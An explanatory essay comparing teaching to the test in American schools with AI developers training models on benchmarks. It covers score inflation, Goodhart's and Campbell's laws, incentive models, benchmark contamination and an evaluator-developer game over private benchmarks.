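# Teaching to the test in schools as a model for training AI on benchmarks

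## Tests as samples, and how schools and AI developers came to be judged by them

Teaching to the test means preparing pupils for a particular exam at the expense of the wider subject it covers. American governments have judged schools by their pupils' test scores for several decades, and researchers there have often found that scores rose faster than knowledge. Similarly, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) compare their systems on published sets of questions called benchmarks, and can train a system on material that resembles those questions. Several writers have therefore used research on schools to explain AI scores.

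### What a test score stands for

A test cannot cover everything in eighth-grade mathematics, so its developer lists what the subject includes, decides how much weight each part deserves, and writes a limited number of questions from that list. The whole body of knowledge and skill is called the domain, and the questions are a small sample of it.

Daniel Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, explains how a test works as a sample by imagining a magazine that wants interns with strong vocabularies. The editor can't test every word an applicant might know, so the test has 40. Words that everyone knows ("bath", "carpet") or nobody knows ("siliculose") wouldn't help tell applicants apart, so the editor picks words of middling difficulty, such as "feckless". Swapping "feckless" for the equally hard "parsimonious" would change some applicants' scores but not the average of a large group. The 40 words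 matter only as evidence about the thousands of words that the editor left out.

A political poll works the same way, as Koretz told the *Education Week* blogger Eduwonkette (2008), in *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*. A pollster who interviews a thousand voters wants to know about the millions who never got a call. Koretz added that leaving out most of the domain does little harm while the stakes are low. The trouble starts when people have a reason to work on the sampled part alone. (Imagine a campaign that got hold of the pollster's call list and canvassed only those homes: the poll would move and the election would not.)

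Specialists apply the word "valid" to conclusions drawn from scores, not to tests. In Koretz's example, a good final exam in a statistics course supports conclusions about a student's knowledge of statistics but very few conclusions about the rest of the student's mathematics. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a given conclusion about an ability.

### Score inflation and the second test

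Now suppose someone teaches every applicant the 40 words just before the magazine's test. Scores rise sharply, but vocabularies grow by 40 words at most, and the editor hires whoever learned those words best. Koretz calls this score inflation, meaning an increase in scores without a matching increase in proficiency across the domain. The preparation caused the inflation, even though the words were fine. Koretz distinguishes seven kinds of preparation, from better teaching to cheating. In the interview with Eduwonkette, Koretz pointed out that inflation also requires some predictability, because people can prepare this way only if they know something about the coming test's content, format or scoring, and they usually do.

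The problem can be exposed by an audit test, a second test of the same domain that nobody has specifically prepared for. The magazine's editor could use another 40 words of equal difficulty. If applicants who would have scored 20 before the lesson now score 38 on the first list and 20 on the second, the lesson has taught them only the words on the first list.

The usual audit test for American schools is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which is given to samples of pupils and has no consequences for them or their schools. If a state reports rising reading scores on its own test while its NAEP scores stay flat, the gain is open to doubt. But the measurement specialist Robert Linn warned in *Assessments and Accountability* (2001) that such a divergence does not prove NAEP right and the state test misleading. The two tests may cover somewhat different material.

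Different tests also use different scales, so researchers convert gains into standard deviation (SD) units, which express a change relative to the spread of scores among test takers. In a hypothetical example, a state test has an SD of 100 points and scores rise by 40. That is a gain of 0.4 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 66th if scores follow a bell curve. If NAEP has an SD of 40 points in this example and scores rise by 4 over the same years, the gain is 0.1 SD, so three quarters of the state test's gain does not show up on the audit test.

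### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that achievement tests could be useful indicators while teachers were trying to make their pupils broadly competent. Once teachers aim at the scores themselves, he warned, the tests stop being good indicators and also distort education. One of Campbell's examples came from Texarkana, where contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on each pupil's gain on an achievement test. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors argued in their defence that the agreed goal had been higher scores on that one test, and that they had delivered them.

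More generally, Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will try to manipulate it, and the more its use will corrupt the activity it was meant to monitor.

A year earlier the British economist Charles Goodhart had made a related point about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is best known in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Under both laws, the measure becomes less informative. Campbell's law includes the further claim that the work being measured gets worse, which needs its own evidence, because a score could become useless as a measure while pupils went on learning as much as before. Neither law predicts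 how large the effect will be.

### How American tests acquired stakes

According to Linn's *Test-Based Accountability*, American schools before the 1960s used standardised tests mainly to inform teachers and parents. In 1973 only two states made pupils pass a test of minimum competency to graduate from high school. By 1983, 34 states had such a requirement for graduation or for moving up a grade. That year a national commission published *A Nation at Risk*, which warned of a "rising tide of mediocrity" in schools. All 50 states responded with reforms, most of which relied on tests.

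A few years later the scores looked very good, and John Jacob Cannell, a physician, asked why in *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* (1987). He had noticed that third graders in West Virginia, one of the poorest states, stood at the 65th percentile nationally, and he then surveyed the other states. All 32 states that tested elementary pupils statewide were above the national norm, and so were 82 percent of the 3,503 districts for which he had results. People named this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average.

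Every child in the country can in principle score above average, because publishers compared pupils with a "norm group" that had taken the test years before. Cannell blamed the high scores partly on publishers for setting their norms too low to begin with, since states beat the norm even in the first year of a new test. He also blamed schools for working the unchanging questions into their lessons. California, Maine and Wisconsin, which used multiple test forms or tested different schools each year, were the only states to report no improvement. In Washington, D.C., elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points when the district replaced a seventeen-year-old edition of its test. But West Virginia had changed editions in 1984 without a significant drop, which Cannell attributed to publishers making some of the newer tests easier.

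Publishers and officials rejected most of this. In *Normed Tests Skewed To Find Most Pupils 'Above Average'* (Rothman, 1987), they said that pupils really had improved since the tests were normed, and one cited NAEP and college-admissions scores. In 1990, Linn and two colleagues found that scores typically climbed for a few years after a state adopted a test and almost always dropped sharply in the first year of its replacement. Linn takes the drop as evidence that the gains came from teachers' familiarity with one specific test. This is plausible, but a new test also brings newer norms, which would be harder to beat if pupils had improved. Comparing the gains with NAEP scores avoids this problem. According to *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, a later paper from the same line of research, NAEP did not support the gains of the late 1980s, which were partly spurious.

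Researchers call a test high-stakes when its results bring rewards or penalties to pupils, teachers or schools. In *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, Phelps (2017) calls it a popular fallacy that high stakes caused the inflation. The timing gives his objection some support, because Linn dates most formal rewards and sanctions for schools to after Cannell's survey. In the 1990s states replaced commercial tests with ones that followed their own curriculum standards, and began to pay successful schools, put weak ones on probation and occasionally replace a principal. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 extended sanctions across the country. States had to test mathematics and reading every year in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school, and all pupils were to reach proficiency by 2014. A federally funded school that kept missing its yearly targets, for the whole school or for any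 one of several groups of pupils, faced penalties that grew more severe each year.

### Benchmarks and how developers train for them

The AI counterpart of a school test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. One well-known benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects.

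Developers build a language model in stages, and they can raise its benchmark score at each one. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to get better at predicting the next word. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower data, often prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and the training makes answers like those more likely.

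The stages of training differ hugely in price. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) estimated costs for a small model with four billion parameters. At their prices, pretraining on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) costs about $13,000, and fine-tuning on 100,000 examples costs $20. They then worked out which stage would be the cheapest way to improve the model on each question in several benchmarks. It was fine-tuning for half of the questions, reinforcement learning for a third and pretraining for only 14 percent. These proportions may not hold for commercial models, which are far larger. Still, the result suggests that a developer who wants a higher score will often find it cheaper to adjust an existing model than to do more pretraining.

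AI developers want higher scores. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, write that a high ranking affects investment, purchasing and users' opinion of a product, although they offer no figures. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, adds that researchers gain publications, citations and press coverage from a record score. But Fodor also cites interviews with 19 analysts, academics and industry professionals who had used benchmarks when choosing or developing models, and most of them doubted that the scores had much to do with real tasks. So a high ranking may attract a buyer's attention without settling the purchase. This pressure from markets and reputation is harder to document than a penalty in a federal law.

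### Contamination and training on the test task

A developer's training data can raise a benchmark score in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is contamination, where the training data includes the benchmark's own questions or answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that this can happen by chance or by design. It can happen by chance because people post benchmark questions online and developers collect web text in bulk. The closest school equivalent is the lesson on the magazine's 40 words.

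Training on the test task means training a model on problems like a benchmark's, but not on the benchmark's own questions. If a benchmark consists of arithmetic word problems with single-number answers, a developer might train the model on 100,000 newly generated problems of that form. A school does something similar when it hands out practice papers. Fodor argues that a model can learn statistical regularities of the task from such examples, and so score higher without getting better at general reasoning.

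The distinction matters when checking a score. Deleting every copy of the benchmark from the training data deals with contamination, and so does writing new questions in the same format, but neither removes the advantage of a model that has practised on 100,000 similar questions. The distinction also matters when judging the developer, because memorised answers are useless outside the benchmark, whereas a model that has worked through many new arithmetic problems may have become better at arithmetic.

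In practice, contamination can be hard to distinguish from benchmark-shaped data. Song and colleagues define contamination more broadly, to include paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic variants of the original questions, and some of these would pass for benchmark-shaped data. Scores can also be inflated without any suspicious data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes "adaptive overfitting", in which developers run the same benchmark repeatedly and use the results to guide their choices. Someone who tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the highest scorer has partly selected for luck on those particular questions.

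### Comparisons between the two fields

In 2020, benchmarks in language research normally came with data for training as well as for testing. In a footnote to *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020), the linguist David Schlangen observed that this made them both the testing instrument and the training material. Schlangen likened this to a school that prepares its pupils specifically for its tests, and remarked that in a school people would think this undermined the test.

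Researchers trained models on the tasks they tested because they wanted to measure how well a learning algorithm could learn a given task from a given dataset. Schlangen contrasted this with ordinary computing benchmarks, which measure systems that have some other main purpose. Today's general-purpose models do have other purposes, because people use them for work that no benchmark contains. The school comparison therefore fits them better than it fitted the models of 2020.

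Fodor starts from intelligence tests, where coaching raises a person's score but makes it a worse predictor of performance on other tasks. Fodor expects the problem to be worse for language models, because developers can adapt a model's design, data and training to a test much more thoroughly than a tutor can adapt a person. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) draws a similar parallel with coaching and with test takers' prior exposure to questions. Haupt and colleagues take an economic approach, grouping teaching to the test with hospital payment schemes and police statistics as cases where using a single index shifts effort towards whatever it measures.

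*A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science Topics* (2026) borrows from educational measurement. It treats a benchmark as a sample of a domain and interprets the scores as observed performance, without inferring an underlying competence. That restraint seems right, given the warning in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a test specialists have validated on people cannot simply be applied to a model, because its validity depends on assumptions about who is taking it. For instance, an algebra exam assumes that a pupil who solves eight equations could also solve a ninth with different letters, and this assumption has to be checked for a model.

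## Theory: when a higher score means more knowledge, and when it does not

The value of a test gain depends on whether learning carries over from the questions on the test to the material it leaves out. In an invented example, a domain consists of 100 equally important skills, and the pupils in a class succeed on 50 percent of their attempts at each one. The state test covers the same 20 skills every year. The teacher notices, spends most of the year on those 20, and raises the success rate on them to 80 percent. The other 80 skills get less time than before, and the success rate on them falls to 40 percent.

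The class's test score rises from 50 to 80, but the pupils' average over all 100 skills falls from 50 to 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48, so they know slightly less than they did a year ago. The test score rose 30 points while the average over all skills fell 2, so the test score is inflated by 32 points.

### The transfer share

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let p be the share of the domain that the test covers and G the gain on the tested material. The transfer share, t, is the gain on untested material divided by the gain on tested material, so untested skills change by tG. The domain as a whole then gains pG + (1 − p)tG. Subtracting that from the test gain leaves a short formula:

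inflation = G(1 − p)(1 − t)

In the example p is 0.2, G is 30 and t is −10/30, or −1/3. Here is what the same 30-point test gain would mean at other values of t:

| Transfer share (t) | Change in untested skills | Change in whole domain | Inflation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1/3 | −10 | −2 | 32 |
| 0 | 0 | +6 | 24 |
| 0.5 | +15 | +18 | 12 |
| 1 | +30 | +30 | 0 |

A negative t means that pupils got worse at the untested material, as happens when a teacher neglects it. Mild neglect can still leave pupils better off overall. If the test covers a fifth of the domain, the total falls only when t is below −0.25. At t = −0.1, the untested skills fall by 3 points, but the total still rises by 3.6.

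Most real tests cover far less than a fifth of their domain. A typical high school student knows 11,000 root words, according to *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation* (Eduwonkette, 2008), and Koretz's vocabulary test uses 40 words to represent them. That makes p less than 0.4 percent, so inflation is almost exactly G(1 − t), and for a given G it depends almost entirely on t. Much the same is true of a benchmark that is meant to measure "reasoning" with a few thousand questions.

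Score reports show the gain G, but t has to be estimated from other evidence, such as an audit test. An audit test that samples the domain evenly measures the gain in the whole domain. If s is the fraction of the original gain that shows up on the audit test, then t = (s − p)/(1 − p). For the hypothetical state whose pupils gained 0.4 SD on its own test and 0.1 SD on NAEP, s is 0.25. If the state test covered a fifth of the domain, t would be about 0.06, meaning that almost none of the gain would have carried over to the untested part.

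### Weights in the test and weights in the conclusion

The formula gives all skills equal weight and assumes that a pupil who answers a question correctly has the skill it tests. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) sets out a more general way to tell meaningful gains from inflated ones, and *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) restates it.

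In this framework, a test is a bundle of "performance elements", meaning everything that affects how people do on it. Some elements are topics, such as adding fractions. Others are incidental, such as a multiple-choice format. An element's test weight is how strongly the score responds to performance on it, and its inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. The two often differ. Tests are short, so many important topics have a test weight of zero. The question format may have a substantial test weight, although nobody cares about it for its own sake.

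Inflation arises when gains fall on elements whose test weight differs from their inference weight. It equals the sum, over all elements, of each element's gain multiplied by the difference between its two weights (test minus inference). In the 100-skill example, each tested skill makes up 5 percent of the test but 1 percent of the domain, so the 20 tested skills, with their 30-point gains, contribute 20 × 0.04 × 30 = 24 points of inflation. Each untested skill has a weight of zero in the test and 1 percent in the domain, so the 80 losses of 10 points contribute another 80 × 0.01 × 10 = 8. The total is 32 points, as before, with 24 from overweighting the tested skills and 8 from neglecting the others.

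Koretz uses the weights to separate two kinds of preparation. Reallocation means moving effort from material with little or no test weight to material with a high weight, as the teacher in the example does. Each measurement may be accurate, since the pupils really can do the 20 skills at 80 percent. The error is assuming that they can do the other 80 skills equally well. Reallocation can be an improvement if the material that gains time matters more to the conclusion than the material that loses it.

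Coaching is preparation aimed mainly at the incidental elements. Koretz gives the example of whole-number solutions to the Pythagorean theorem, such as a right-angled triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. Test writers like these because the answers come out neatly, and a preparation book for the Massachusetts tests advised pupils to memorise the common ones. A pupil who has done so can find the longest side when the other two are 3 and 4, but may not be able to when they are 4 and 6. The score then overstates even the tested skill, so part of G in the formula is not real. If 10 of the 30 points came from such tricks and the untested skills stayed where they were, the domain would gain 4 points instead of the 6 the formula suggests. Koretz accepts coaching in one case, when a test's format is so strange that it would otherwise hold pupils' scores down.

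Whether a gain counts as inflated also depends on how broad a conclusion people draw from it. If a school moves teaching time from history to mathematics, its mathematics scores can accurately measure students' knowledge of mathematics, but they are misleading as a measure of the whole education the school provides.

Teaching to a test can inflate scores even when everything on the test is worth learning. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) concludes that matching tests to curriculum standards is sensible but does not protect against inflation. Koretz heard the common objection, that teaching to a good test is harmless because it covers worthwhile material, from the principal of a high-scoring school who was angry at critics of the practice. Koretz's answer, which Eduwonkette quotes at length, is that "Alignment is just reallocation by another name."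 Focusing on valuable material is better than wasting time, but the amount of inflation also depends on the value of whatever received less attention. Even if all 20 tested skills were excellent things to know, the score at t = 0 would still overstate the gain by 24 points.

### Why people neglect what nobody measures

This concern predates both Campbell's law and Goodhart's law. Koretz recalls that in 1951 E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised achievement tests, warned that whatever a widely used test measures tends to become "the real objective of instruction". Lindquist expected the test to become less and less closely related to the broader achievement it was supposed to represent.

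Economists later explained the behaviour as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as a school authority, can observe only some of the results of an agent's work, such as a teacher's. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought that teachers would work harder, while opponents thought that they would stop encouraging curiosity and good writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test. Standard theory supported the first view because it assumed that the agent had a single task, so stronger incentives could only produce more work. When the agent has two tasks, pay also shifts the agent's attention from one to the other.

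In their model, a teacher puts effort into basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and into higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The authority pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α for each point on the test. The teacher keeps adding effort on basic skills until a little more would cost as much, in time and trouble, as the bonus it brings. Holmstrom and Milgrom work out which bonus is best for both sides taken together:

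α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the authority's benefits from slightly more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how quickly each task gets more burdensome as the teacher does more of the other. The denominator lowers the bonus when the teacher dislikes risk (r) and the test is noisy (σ²), since a noisy test makes part of the salary depend on chance.

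The numerator matters more here. The ratio −C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount by which the teacher's effort on higher-order thinking changes for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. It plays roughly the part for effort that t plays for learning. (They are not identical, because learning can also spill over: a pupil who gets better at arithmetic may find algebra easier without any extra teaching.)

As a made-up example, suppose the test is perfectly accurate, so that the denominator is 1, and B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If each unit of extra effort on basic skills takes half a unit of effort from higher-order thinking, the best bonus is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it instead adds half a unit of effort on higher-order thinking, because the tasks help each other, the best bonus is 1.5. If the tasks compete again but higher-order thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills, the formula gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5,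 which is a fine for good test results. A teacher could easily avoid that fine by letting scores drop, so the sensible policy is to pay no bonus, even though the test is perfectly accurate and basic skills are worth having.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for work where all the tasks draw on one pool of attention. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage, because any bonus would draw all of the agent's attention to the measured one. This assumes that people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, and Holmstrom and Milgrom state that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking unprompted. The argument is weaker if many teachers would coast on a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a salary.

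Incentives other than money can also inflate scores. Koretz argues that the important factor is whether teachers feel strong pressure to raise scores, and notes that the first study to identify score inflation took place in a district without the kind of tangible sanctions used today. AI developers face this looser kind of pressure from customers, investors and the press. No single party can replace that pressure with a fixed wage, but an evaluator can choose what to measure and how much to reveal in advance.

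### Announcing the questions or hiding them

Keeping a test unpredictable to prevent score inflation can backfire, as Lazear (2006) shows in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. He compares a test to a police force that can watch only some of the roads. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep their locations secret, drivers may slow down everywhere, or they may decide that the chance of a fine is too small to matter and speed everywhere.

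The 100-skill domain can illustrate the trade-off, with a pupil who starts out knowing none of it. Suppose that each skill the pupil has learned earns a reward worth 10 if it appears on the test, and that the test again covers 20 skills. If the pupil doesn't know which 20, learning any one skill brings an expected reward of 2. The result depends on what learning costs:

| Effort to learn one skill | Skills learned if the 20 are secret | Skills learned if the 20 are announced |
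| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the questions secret is far better for the pupil who learns easily. But it leaves the pupil with a cost of 5 no incentive to learn, whereas announcing the questions would lead that pupil to learn 20 skills. Lengthening the test to 60 skills would raise the expected reward to 6, and the same pupil would then learn all 100 without any announcement. Lazear concludes that the best rule depends on the costs of learning and monitoring, and that incentives should be concentrated on announced material for people who find learning hard.

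His argument separates how accurate a score is from how much the pupil has learned. The pupil who learns the 20 announced skills gets a perfect score while knowing a fifth of the domain, so the score is badly inflated. If the tested skills were kept secret, the same pupil would learn nothing and score zero, which would be accurate. An inflated score can therefore go with more knowledge than an accurate one. Anyone judging a testing policy has to ask what people would have learned without it as well as how far the score can be trusted.

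School authorities also keep tests predictable so that they can compare results from one year to the next. Putting two tests on the same scale usually requires some common questions and a similar format, but these features also let teachers coach students for the test. *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2012) proposes avoiding this conflict by paying teachers according to ranks.

Barlevy and Neal's scheme groups each pupil with all the others in the school system who began the year at the same level in a comparable classroom. Everyone takes a test at the end of the year, and each pupil gets a percentile rank within the group. A teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of these ranks over the class. They interpret each rank as the share of contests the teacher won against teachers of similar pupils. A pupil at the 50th percentile did as well as or better than half of the group, so the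 teacher gets credit for beating half of the other pupils' teachers. Under the assumptions of their model, the scheme leads every teacher to put the socially best amount of effort into each pupil.

Ranking requires only that everyone take the same test in a given year. The next year's test can have new questions in a new format, which leaves teachers no particular form to teach to. But ranks cannot show whether pupils as a whole are improving, since half will be below the middle in any year. Barlevy and Neal would measure that with a separate test without stakes, much as researchers use NAEP. They acknowledge that their scheme does not address cheating, or qualities such as creativity that no test covers. *Pay by Design* reports that, in a later randomised trial in 216 primary schools in western China, this way of paying teachers outperformed two simpler ones. The trial varied how pupils'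 scores counted towards pay, so it supports the ranking more directly than it supports changing the test each year.

### A model of AI developers facing a private benchmark

AI leaderboards already rank models, and their organisers face the same choice about what to reveal. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this choice as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The game includes a large but finite set of tasks that people might want an AI model to do. Each task has a social relevance, μ, which can be thought of as the probability that a user brings that task to the model. The evaluator wants a high average score across all the tasks, weighted by μ, but knows of only some of them. The developer may know of others and wants only a high published score.

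The game starts when the evaluator announces a scoring rule and a procedure for choosing tasks. The developer then picks a model, and the evaluator runs the test. If the evaluator has published a fixed set of tasks, the developer picks whichever model does best on that set, because tasks outside it don't affect the score. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can fix this in every case. They suppose there is one extra task, unknown to the evaluator, on which some model that falls short on the published set does so well that it would be the best choice for society. The developer still picks a different model, one that does better on the published set.

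This worst-case result shows that a fixed benchmark cannot guarantee broad ability, but it doesn't show how often one fails to produce it. If training for the published tasks improved the others just as much (a transfer share of 1), the developer's preferred model might suit society well enough.

Now suppose the evaluator keeps its tasks private and scores the model on one drawn at random. The developer has to guess which tasks might come up, and does best by training for each task in proportion to how likely it thinks that task is to appear. These can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. For example, if the developer suspects there is a test for dangerous medical advice, it has a reason to work on medical advice, and the evaluator benefits even if it has no such test.

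How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4B · TV(μ, π̃)

Here μ is the social relevance of the tasks, and π̃ is the developer's belief about which tasks the evaluator will use. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if no task has a positive probability in both. The factor of 4 arises because the developer can both underrate the best model and overrate the one it picks, and the proof allows an error of up to 2B · TV for each.

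For example, suppose 50 percent of use is coding, 30 percent is writing and 20 percent is medical advice, while the developer expects 60, 30 and 10 percent. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 points, so TV is 0.1. If scores run from 0 to 100 and B is 100, the model could be up to 40 points worse than the best one. That is a weak guarantee, given that the developer's guess was fairly good. No model can fall short by more than B, so the bound gives no information once TV exceeds 0.25.

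Society benefits when developers expect the test to match real use, whether or not it does. A developer who correctly worked out that the evaluator had only coding tasks would go back to training for coding alone. Keeping a narrow benchmark secret therefore works partly because developers think it is broader than it is, and repeated testing shows them that it is narrow.

Repetition is hard to avoid, because a score based on one random task is too noisy to help anyone much in choosing a model. Drawing k tasks each time cuts the variance of the score to roughly 1/k. But the developer sees which tasks came up and learns the evaluator's habits. Let m be the total number of tasks revealed so far (k times the number of rounds), and let |F| be the number of tasks in the collection. For a developer who knows all the tasks and starts with beliefs that match real use, the loss is at most 4B · m/(m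 + |F|). With 400 tasks in the collection, this bound stays below B for 33 rounds if each round reveals 4 tasks, but for only 4 rounds if each reveals 32. After that the bound no longer guarantees any protection, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

Truong and colleagues simulated the game using the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and gave the evaluator tasks that involved only four of them. Publishing more of those tasks did not help, because the developer still trained for the same four skills. A private random draw came close to the best possible result when the developer knew about nearly all eight skills and had enough sample tasks to train on. Over 200 rounds, society's loss grew steadily if the evaluator never changed its mix of tasks, but rose and then shrank if the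 evaluator kept finding and filling gaps.

The simulation also gives each model a fixed amount of capacity, so getting better at the tested skills means getting worse at others. Real models may or may not face this tradeoff, and a published benchmark would do less harm if training on mathematics also improved coding. The simulation cannot show the effects of coaching or contamination either, because it treats a model's score on a task as its true ability at that task.

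In this theory, the evaluator's best long-term defence is to fill the gaps in what its tasks cover. It would learn of these gaps from users' complaints or from audits, and the faster it fills them, the more tasks it can safely reveal. Truong and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for how many to reveal per round. With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 10 percent per round and task scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the rule gives three or four. Doubling the correction rate raises that to about five. Many existing benchmarks, by contrast, publish every task and seldom change. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. They also concede that private tests are harder for outsiders to check.

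Lazear would object to the assumption in *Strategic Evaluation* that extra training costs the developer nothing. His pupils find learning costly and stop when the expected reward is too small. The developer cares only about the score, so it never gives up, and secrecy can only broaden its efforts. It behaves like Lazear's pupil with a cost of 1. That may be realistic for skills that a developer can add with cheap fine-tuning, but it is less realistic where training needs expensive data. Suppose that good data for a rarely spoken language costs $100,000, that doing well on a test of that language would be worth $1 million to the developer, and that the chance of such a test is 1 percent. The expected return is $10,000, so the developer leaves the language out. An evaluator who wanted it covered would do better to announce the test, but would then have to accept that the developer may ignore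 the other rare languages.

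## What teachers and AI developers do to raise scores: surveys, records and disclosures

The pupils in Lazear's model and the developers in *Strategic Evaluation* choose only what to study or train for. Real teachers and developers have more options, some of which involve no learning. Koretz and colleagues sort schools' possible responses to pressure for higher scores into seven types: teaching more, working harder, working more effectively, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. The first three usually produce real gains, while cheating produces none. Reallocation, alignment and coaching can produce real gains, score inflation or both.

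Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, list coaching, reallocation, cheating and triage among the unwanted effects of judging schools by tests. In triage, a school concentrates on the pupils whose results will most improve its rating. AI developers have counterparts to nearly all of these practices, but outsiders know about them mainly from what the developers choose to disclose.

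### How teachers explained their own schools' gains

Kentucky's state test in the 1990s, KIRIS, relied heavily on tasks other than multiple choice. The state paid schools whose scores improved and was preparing sanctions for schools whose scores did not. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed teachers and principals across the state for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. Teachers described both broad changes in their lessons and narrow test preparation, but they credited the first gains at their own schools far more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

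Koretz, Mitchell and colleagues surveyed Maryland teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Maryland School Performance Assessment Program* (1996). About half of the teachers said that practice tests and familiarity with the test had contributed significantly to their school's gains. Only 15 to 20 percent said the same of improvements in knowledge and skills.

These are opinions, but resentment of the test probably didn't lead the Maryland educators to belittle its results, since most of them supported it as a way of reforming schools. A better objection is that both states had introduced an unfamiliar kind of test, so pupils may have scored below their real ability in the first year. Some of the early gain from familiarity would then have corrected an error. The surveys can't separate that correction from inflation, and Koretz and colleagues say only that the first Maryland gains may have been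 inflated.

### Teaching more, working harder and working more effectively

A school teaches more when it adds an hour of mathematics to the week or opens on Saturdays. A teacher works harder by marking homework the same evening and going through the mistakes the next day, and works more effectively by finding a clearer way to explain fractions. Koretz expects all of these to raise achievement, at least up to a point, and supporters of high-stakes testing hope for them. But the effort can still be wasted, for example if the school spends the extra hour on practice papers, which increases coaching as well as teaching.

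For an AI developer, teaching more means training on more data. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports 36 trillion tokens of pretraining data, twice as much as for the previous generation of Qwen models. Working harder has no exact equivalent, because a model does not choose how much effort to put into training, but a developer can spend more computation on the later stages. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in its paper on DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) that it spent more than 10 percent as much on the stages after pretraining as on pretraining itself.

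The most striking example of a more effective method is hard to classify. DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on its reasoning model R1 describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which the company trained by reinforcement learning, using a program to check its final answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students, the model's success rate rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent.

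DeepSeek took its mathematical training problems from competitions held before 2023, so the model had not trained on the 2024 questions. But it had trained on many contest problems with short answers that a program can check, which is the same kind of task as the test. The gain could reflect better reasoning, more skill at contests, or both, and the score alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributed. A school that hired an excellent teacher and also handed out ten years of past papers would have the same difficulty explaining a rise in its exam results.

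### Reallocation

Kentucky tested some subjects in grades 4, 7 and 11 and others in grades 5, 8 and 11, which made it possible to observe reallocation by comparing tested and untested grades. *Unintended Consequences of Test-Based Accountability when Testing in 'Milepost' Grades* documents substantial differences in teaching between them. A school that cared only about learning would have little reason to change its teaching so sharply from one grade to the next, because a ten-year-old needs a subject about as much as a nine-year-old does.

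Teachers also shift their effort when their own jobs depend on scores. New York City changed its rules on tenure, which gives a teacher job security, so that value-added counted for more. Value-added is an estimate of how far a teacher raised pupils' test scores beyond what their earlier results predicted. Dinerstein found that teachers responded by increasing their value-added and doing less of the work that did not count towards tenure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this substitution when two tasks compete for a teacher's effort.

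The New York rule also helped the city identify good teachers, because value-added rose most among those who were also better at improving outcomes the city did not reward. The city could observe only part of a teacher's work, which made its tenure decisions less accurate, and Dinerstein estimates that the teachers' response to the rule closed 28 percent of this gap in accuracy. Pupils taught before the tenure decision lost out somewhat, since their teachers did less of the unrewarded work.

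Reallocation within a subject can be an improvement, as when a school shifts its teaching from Roman numerals to algebra because the test omits Roman numerals. Koretz gives an example of harmful reallocation, in which teachers concentrate on "power standards", the parts of the curriculum that the test emphasises, and give less attention to other important material.

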